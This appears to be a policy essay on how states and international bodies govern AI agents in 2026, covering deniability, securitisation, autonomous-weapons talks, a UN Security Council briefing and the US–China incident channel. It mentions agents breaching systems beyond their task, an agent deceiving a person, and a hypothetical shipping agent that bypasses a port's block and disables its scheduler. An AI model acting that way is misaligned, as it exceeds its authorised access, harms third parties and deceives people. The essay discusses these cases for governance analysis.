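States already use proxy hackers so that they can deny involvement, and Chatham House (2026) finds important limits to international law's ability to constrain or punish these proxies. An AI agent gives states another excuse, because a government can admit that the agent was its own but say that nobody told it to attack.

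The claim that an agent strayed by accident is a poor legal defence when a state organ ran the agent, but it may work politically because the 2026 incidents showed that agents do stray. Suppose state A would gain 10 points from mapping state B's warning network and lose 30 if B retaliated. If A expects a 50% chance of retaliation, its expected loss is 15, so it holds back. If the excuse reduces that chance to 25%, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the intrusion becomes worthwhile. The excuse is more believable when real accidents are more common, so the same accidents that should make B less alarmed by an intrusion also make it easier for A to disguise a deliberate one.

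B could announce that it will retaliate for any intrusion by A's agents, whatever the cause. That would remove the benefit of lying and give A a strong reason to control its agents, but B might then start a conflict over an accident. More cautiously, B could demand in every case that A end the intrusion, make reparation and provide access to the records, and reserve harsher responses for evidence of intent or repeated "accidents". Under this policy, A might get away with a deliberate intrusion once.

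The excuse also weakens A's ability to deter B. Deterrence depends on a promise as well as a threat, because an adversary has to believe that it will be safe if it holds back. If A says it cannot control its agents, B has less reason to believe that restraint will protect it. A can limit this damage by handing over its records and paying for the harm, which a state that had ordered the intrusion would find harder to do convincingly.

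## How governments and international bodies frame the problem

A government's view of what kind of problem AI agents pose partly determines whether it asks for such records or offers them. An arms control diplomat, a general, an AI researcher and a trade official may all call agents a security risk but mean different things. Each uses a frame, a way of describing a problem that defines what is in danger, what endangers it and which remedy seems appropriate.

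### How an issue becomes a security matter

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter only if someone claims that it threatens the survival of something people value and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. They call this claim a securitising move. It succeeds only if an audience accepts both the threat and the exceptional measures that come with it. In early 2020, for example, governments said that a new virus threatened their citizens' lives, and most people obeyed orders to stay at home that they would have resisted a month earlier.

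Many attempts to frame an issue as a security threat fail or only partly succeed. The United Nations Security Council has debated climate change several times since 2007, but in December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict.

Securitisation theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, but doesn't settle whether they are right. Wæver was wary of securitisation because emergencies tend to bring secrecy and give governments more power, and he generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics. In 2009, Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the theory to computer security. They found that technical experts have unusual authority there because most of the audience cannot judge the danger for itself. Experts on AI agents have unusual authority for the same reason.

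### Four frames

In the oldest of the four frames, the problem is weapons that need rules. A United Nations expert group has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. A broader military frame covers everything armed forces do with AI, including planning and intelligence. Governments have taken up this frame mainly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, and in two General Assembly resolutions, 79/239 and 80/58.

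The frontier safety frame concerns the most capable AI systems, regardless of who uses them. Its standard text is the *International AI Safety Report*. The competition frame is clearest in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan describes AI development as a race for global dominance and calls for fewer regulations, more data centres and tighter export controls.

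| | Weapons regulation | Responsible military use | Frontier AI safety | Great-power competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in danger | Civilians, and human responsibility for killing | Lawful use of force and stability between states | Society, or humanity as a whole | A state's technological lead |
| What endangers it | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Hasty or careless military use of AI | Misuse and loss of control | A rival state, and rules that slow one's own companies |
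| Who speaks | Diplomats, the Red Cross, campaigners | Middle powers, armed forces, research institutes | Scientists and company heads | Political leaders and security officials |
| Remedy | Ban some weapons and restrict others | Shared principles, testing and transparency | Testing, monitoring and incident reports | Faster development and export controls |
| Place of AI agents | Covered if they select and attack targets | A summit panel, but no separate item on the UN's list of priorities | Central | Not named in the US–China summit statements |

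The frames overlap. The Action Plan, for instance, also calls for research into controlling AI systems and for federal capacity to respond to AI incidents.

Arms control diplomats and AI safety researchers mean different things by "control". Diplomats ask whether a person controls a particular attack, so a drone that picks its own targets concerns them even if its army can switch it off at any time. Safety researchers are concerned with whether anyone can still stop a system, such as a program that copies itself across civilian servers and resists removal, even if it never harms a soldier. Governments can therefore all promise "human control" of AI without having agreed on much.

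### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Decisions require consensus among the parties, so one state can block them. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

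One dispute about definitions that affects AI agents is over the word "lethal". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word. Most states wanted to drop it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. The group explored a compromise, which would state that a weapon is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing anyone.

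The other dispute is about what an autonomous weapon has to do by itself. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that the weapon identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The difference could matter when a group of agents divides the work. If one agent identifies vehicles, another ranks them and a third fires, a government could argue that none of them meets the definition. To prevent this, the definition would have to apply to the whole group.

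States came closer to agreement on the human role. Most endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a looser version of "meaningful human control". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consider such control an implicit requirement of the laws of war, while the United States considers it useful guidance but not an existing legal duty.

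Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group reached consensus on the elements before the treaty's review conference in November 2026 but left their legal status open. The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

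About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but it might not include the states with the most advanced weapons.

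The new mandate goes further than the old one because it lets the group develop an instrument, not only its elements. For AI agents, how the instrument defines the systems it covers probably matters more than whether it is binding. Even a strict treaty on systems that select and engage targets would not cover an agent that plans an air campaign for a commander to approve, or one that breaks into a power company's network.

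### Responsible military use

Planning agents fit better in the broader frame of military AI. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more capacity, or more developed positions, on autonomous weapons.

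The secretary-general's report of June 2025 lists dangers that also apply to agents, such as less time for targeting decisions, loss of human control and unintended escalation. Agents are not among its 11 priorities for future talks. The closest are autonomy in the use of force and "AI systems that directly support combat operations". A planning agent would fall under the second, but an army's logistics or network agent might not, even though its mistakes could also cause a crisis.

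Resolution 80/58, from December 2025, followed this up with three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, planned for June 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which has the most publicly documented experience of military agents, voted against this forum for sharing such experience, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The third REAIM summit, which Spain hosted on 4 and 5 February 2026, included a panel called "International Security Implications of Agentic AI and its Impact on the Military Domain". According to SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin discussed whether agentic AI poses fundamentally new challenges for peace and security, and which concerns policymakers should prioritize. At another panel, his colleague Alexander Blanchard presented a toolkit for keeping people in charge of the use of force. The agentic AI panel did not commit any government to anything, but it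 shows that AI agents were being discussed in military diplomacy months before the summer's incidents made headlines.

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held a briefing on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more widely available.

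Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the Council along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four had a connection to the Hugging Face attack or to similar incidents. Days earlier, Bengio's panel had described the attack in a brief on AI agents and misalignment.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a nearly textbook securitising move. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports in Arabic that he said misuse and loss of control were grave enough to be matters for the Council, "not only for ministries of economy" or information technology. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling this "the most important global security issue facing the world today". Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could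 contain alone.

The remedies were much less dramatic than the warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises them:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about threats.
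- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as ways to verify commitments and common tests for dangerous models.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to have to share full records of what their agents did.

These are mostly ordinary regulatory measures, whereas under the theory a claim of existential threat should lead to exceptional ones. The speakers may have asked only for what they thought states would accept, as Amodei's wording suggests. They may also have chosen remedies for the failures they knew best. All four called for better reporting or disclosure of incidents, after a summer in which victims and governments had learned about intrusions late.

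The Council's members accepted that AI posed risks but disagreed about what to do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that states should share best practices and build their own expertise. He opposed "a global regulatory scheme" (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express). China's ambassador called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Russia's deputy representative agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide on the controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua).

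The securitising move was therefore only partly successful by the theory's standards. It put frontier AI on the Council's agenda. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier. But the audience did not agree to any exceptional measure. The United States, China and Russia all hold vetoes, so the Council can hardly impose one on the countries where the most capable systems are built.

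### Competition and the US–China dialogue

The competition frame has come closer to full securitisation, at least in the United States. The government restricts sales of advanced chips, a commercial product, to China, one of the world's largest markets, and the affected companies lose revenue. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened these limits again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Trade restrictions on this scale would be hard to justify unless Congress and much of the public already accepted that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous.

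The American and Chinese governments have also talked about AI, with long interruptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers, near San Francisco in 2023, and a meeting in Switzerland the next year that went badly. American officials raised a safety problem in Switzerland, but the Chinese delegation treated it as a move in the competition between the two countries. The delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command, but talks resumed in earnest only after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them both in the spring of 2026.

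After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel "for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but says "AI". The different wording could cause trouble later because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American term that way would conclude that the channel doesn't cover incidents involving any existing agent.

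In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither text defines an incident.

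Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

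Under Bessent's version, a person who starts an operation is "involved" even if agents choose every later step, so the offensive cyber agent that the US Army wants would comply as long as an officer launched it. A commander who approved an agent's plan without reading it would also comply. The word "major" leaves out small operations, including the kind of border incident from which crises often start. The understanding is useful as a public statement that neither leader wants machines to start a war, but it can't serve as a rule until both governments write it down in the same words.

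### A civilian agent between the frames

Suppose an American shipping company asks an AI agent to find out why its containers are stuck in a Chinese port. The port's website blocks the request, so the agent finds a way around it. The agent then tries to move the containers up the queue and accidentally disables the scheduling system. The same system schedules fuel deliveries for Chinese warships, and the Chinese and American navies are in a standoff that week.

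The expert group's work would not apply because the agent is not a weapon, and the resolutions on military AI would not apply because a civilian company was using the agent for a commercial purpose. The frontier safety frame has tools for preventing the intrusion, such as testing and monitoring, but few for dealing with the standoff. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between the UN's work on military and civilian AI, and the General Assembly reinforced it by limiting both its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military uses. The panel's mandate would allow it to study the agent but not the naval crisis.

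In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries would be likely to use the channel if an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the port case, Washington would report the intrusion as soon as it knew under Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's it might wait to see how much damage the delay had done, while Chinese officers wondered whether someone had cut off their fuel deliberately.

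Harm is a poor threshold for requiring notice if the aim is to prevent escalation, because an intrusion that damages nothing can still look like preparation for an attack. The two governments could instead list the kinds of system where an intrusion always requires notice, starting with nuclear command, early warning and military supply. The list would need to be general, because neither side will tell the other which civilian computers its navy depends on.

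Washington might also be unaware of the intrusion. Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Those rules would help only after a company noticed a problem, and OpenAI was slow to do so in the Hugging Face case. In the port case, China would probably detect the failure first, so both governments should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings.

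The channel also covers only two countries. Other countries, such as Australia after the Medicare breach, would need something like the shared reporting system Bengio proposed, which nobody has set up yet.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Exercises based on cases like this one would show officials which office is supposed to act.

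### Who defines the risk

Three of the four people who briefed the Council run AI companies, and critics argue that the industry is defining both the risk and its remedy. The executives' proposals tend to suit their businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ many people to test their models, so common testing standards would cost them relatively little and might burden smaller competitors more. Delangue warned the Council about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else, and recommended open-source models, which his company hosts.

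In dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Delangue also complained that "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" had spread fear about an AI incident. But the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, compared today's AI both to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the beginning of the atomic age. Such comparisons can influence which remedies people consider. People who picture the film's murderous computer think of switching the machine off, while those who picture the atomic age think of an international agency with inspectors. Neither comparison brings to mind routine precautions such as checking a test environment's internet connection.

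Warnings from people with a commercial interest can still be true. Bengio doesn't run an AI company, and British government testers had seen an agent deceive a real person. Some of the proposals would also be uncomfortable for the companies that made them. A duty to report serious incidents quickly would have forced OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach weeks earlier. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued for regulating AI executives by citing their statements that preventing disaster could not be left to them alone.

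The criticism is stronger when it concerns evidence, because companies largely decide who sees their agents' logs. Bruun and colleagues write that powerful states and corporations too easily guide the discussion of AI governance, and they present the UN's scientific panel as a partial remedy. The panel has 40 members from around the world, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. But the panel's independence doesn't give its members access to companies' records. Requiring companies to share those records, as Delangue proposes, would do more to change who defines the risk than adding scientists to the panel, although full records could also reveal private data or teach others how to repeat an attack.

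### Present harms in war

Another criticism is that focusing on future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing in war. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that debates about the most capable models concentrated on hypothetical biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and paid too little attention to the models' present use in surveillance and targeting. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons is open to the same objection, because it would not protect anyone from a hasty airstrike based on a model's recommendation.

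It is hard to show that one subject has displaced the other. According to SIPRI, reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine led policymakers to pay more attention to decision-support systems in 2025. The October vote on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, came weeks after the Council's briefing on frontier AI. In Geneva, binding rules failed because some military powers opposed them and the Convention requires consensus, and less talk about superintelligence would not have changed either fact.

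Khlaaf and colleagues are more persuasive about priorities within the frontier safety frame. Companies test extensively whether their models can help with biological weapons, but nobody outside the armed forces can easily test how a model performs in a targeting cell. The two concerns also share some causes. An officer who can't tell why a system recommended a target, and a developer who can't tell why an agent attacked a company, both need better records and more time. Work on one problem can therefore help with the other if armed forces are willing to take part.

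### Does restraint give away an advantage?

Proponents of the competition frame object to the other three because, in their view, any state that restrains itself helps its rivals. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would "keep it that way", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Bessent argued that keeping this lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

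Chinese officials have had a similar suspicion. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. If China is behind, an agreement to slow down could keep it there permanently. The country in front can object to the same agreement because it fears losing its lead.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of restraint. Reporting an accident doesn't make a country's models any less capable, but it may reveal something about them, so Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. States that have already renounced biological weapons would give up little by banning AI-assisted ones. States would give up more by keeping people involved in military decisions, because much of AI's military appeal is its speed. The greatest sacrifice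 would be a long pause in development that only one side observed.

The two governments seem to have made this distinction in practice. Within a few days in November, Washington tightened its chip controls and, by Bessent's account, agreed with Beijing on human involvement in military decisions. The agreement could still affect competition, although Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". An army that waits for human approval may act more slowly than one that doesn't, and an unwritten understanding gives neither government a way to check whether the other's commanders are really making the decisions. The worry about ceding an advantage is reasonable for restraints of this kind, but it supports the verification systems that Amodei proposed as much as it supports refusing to agree.
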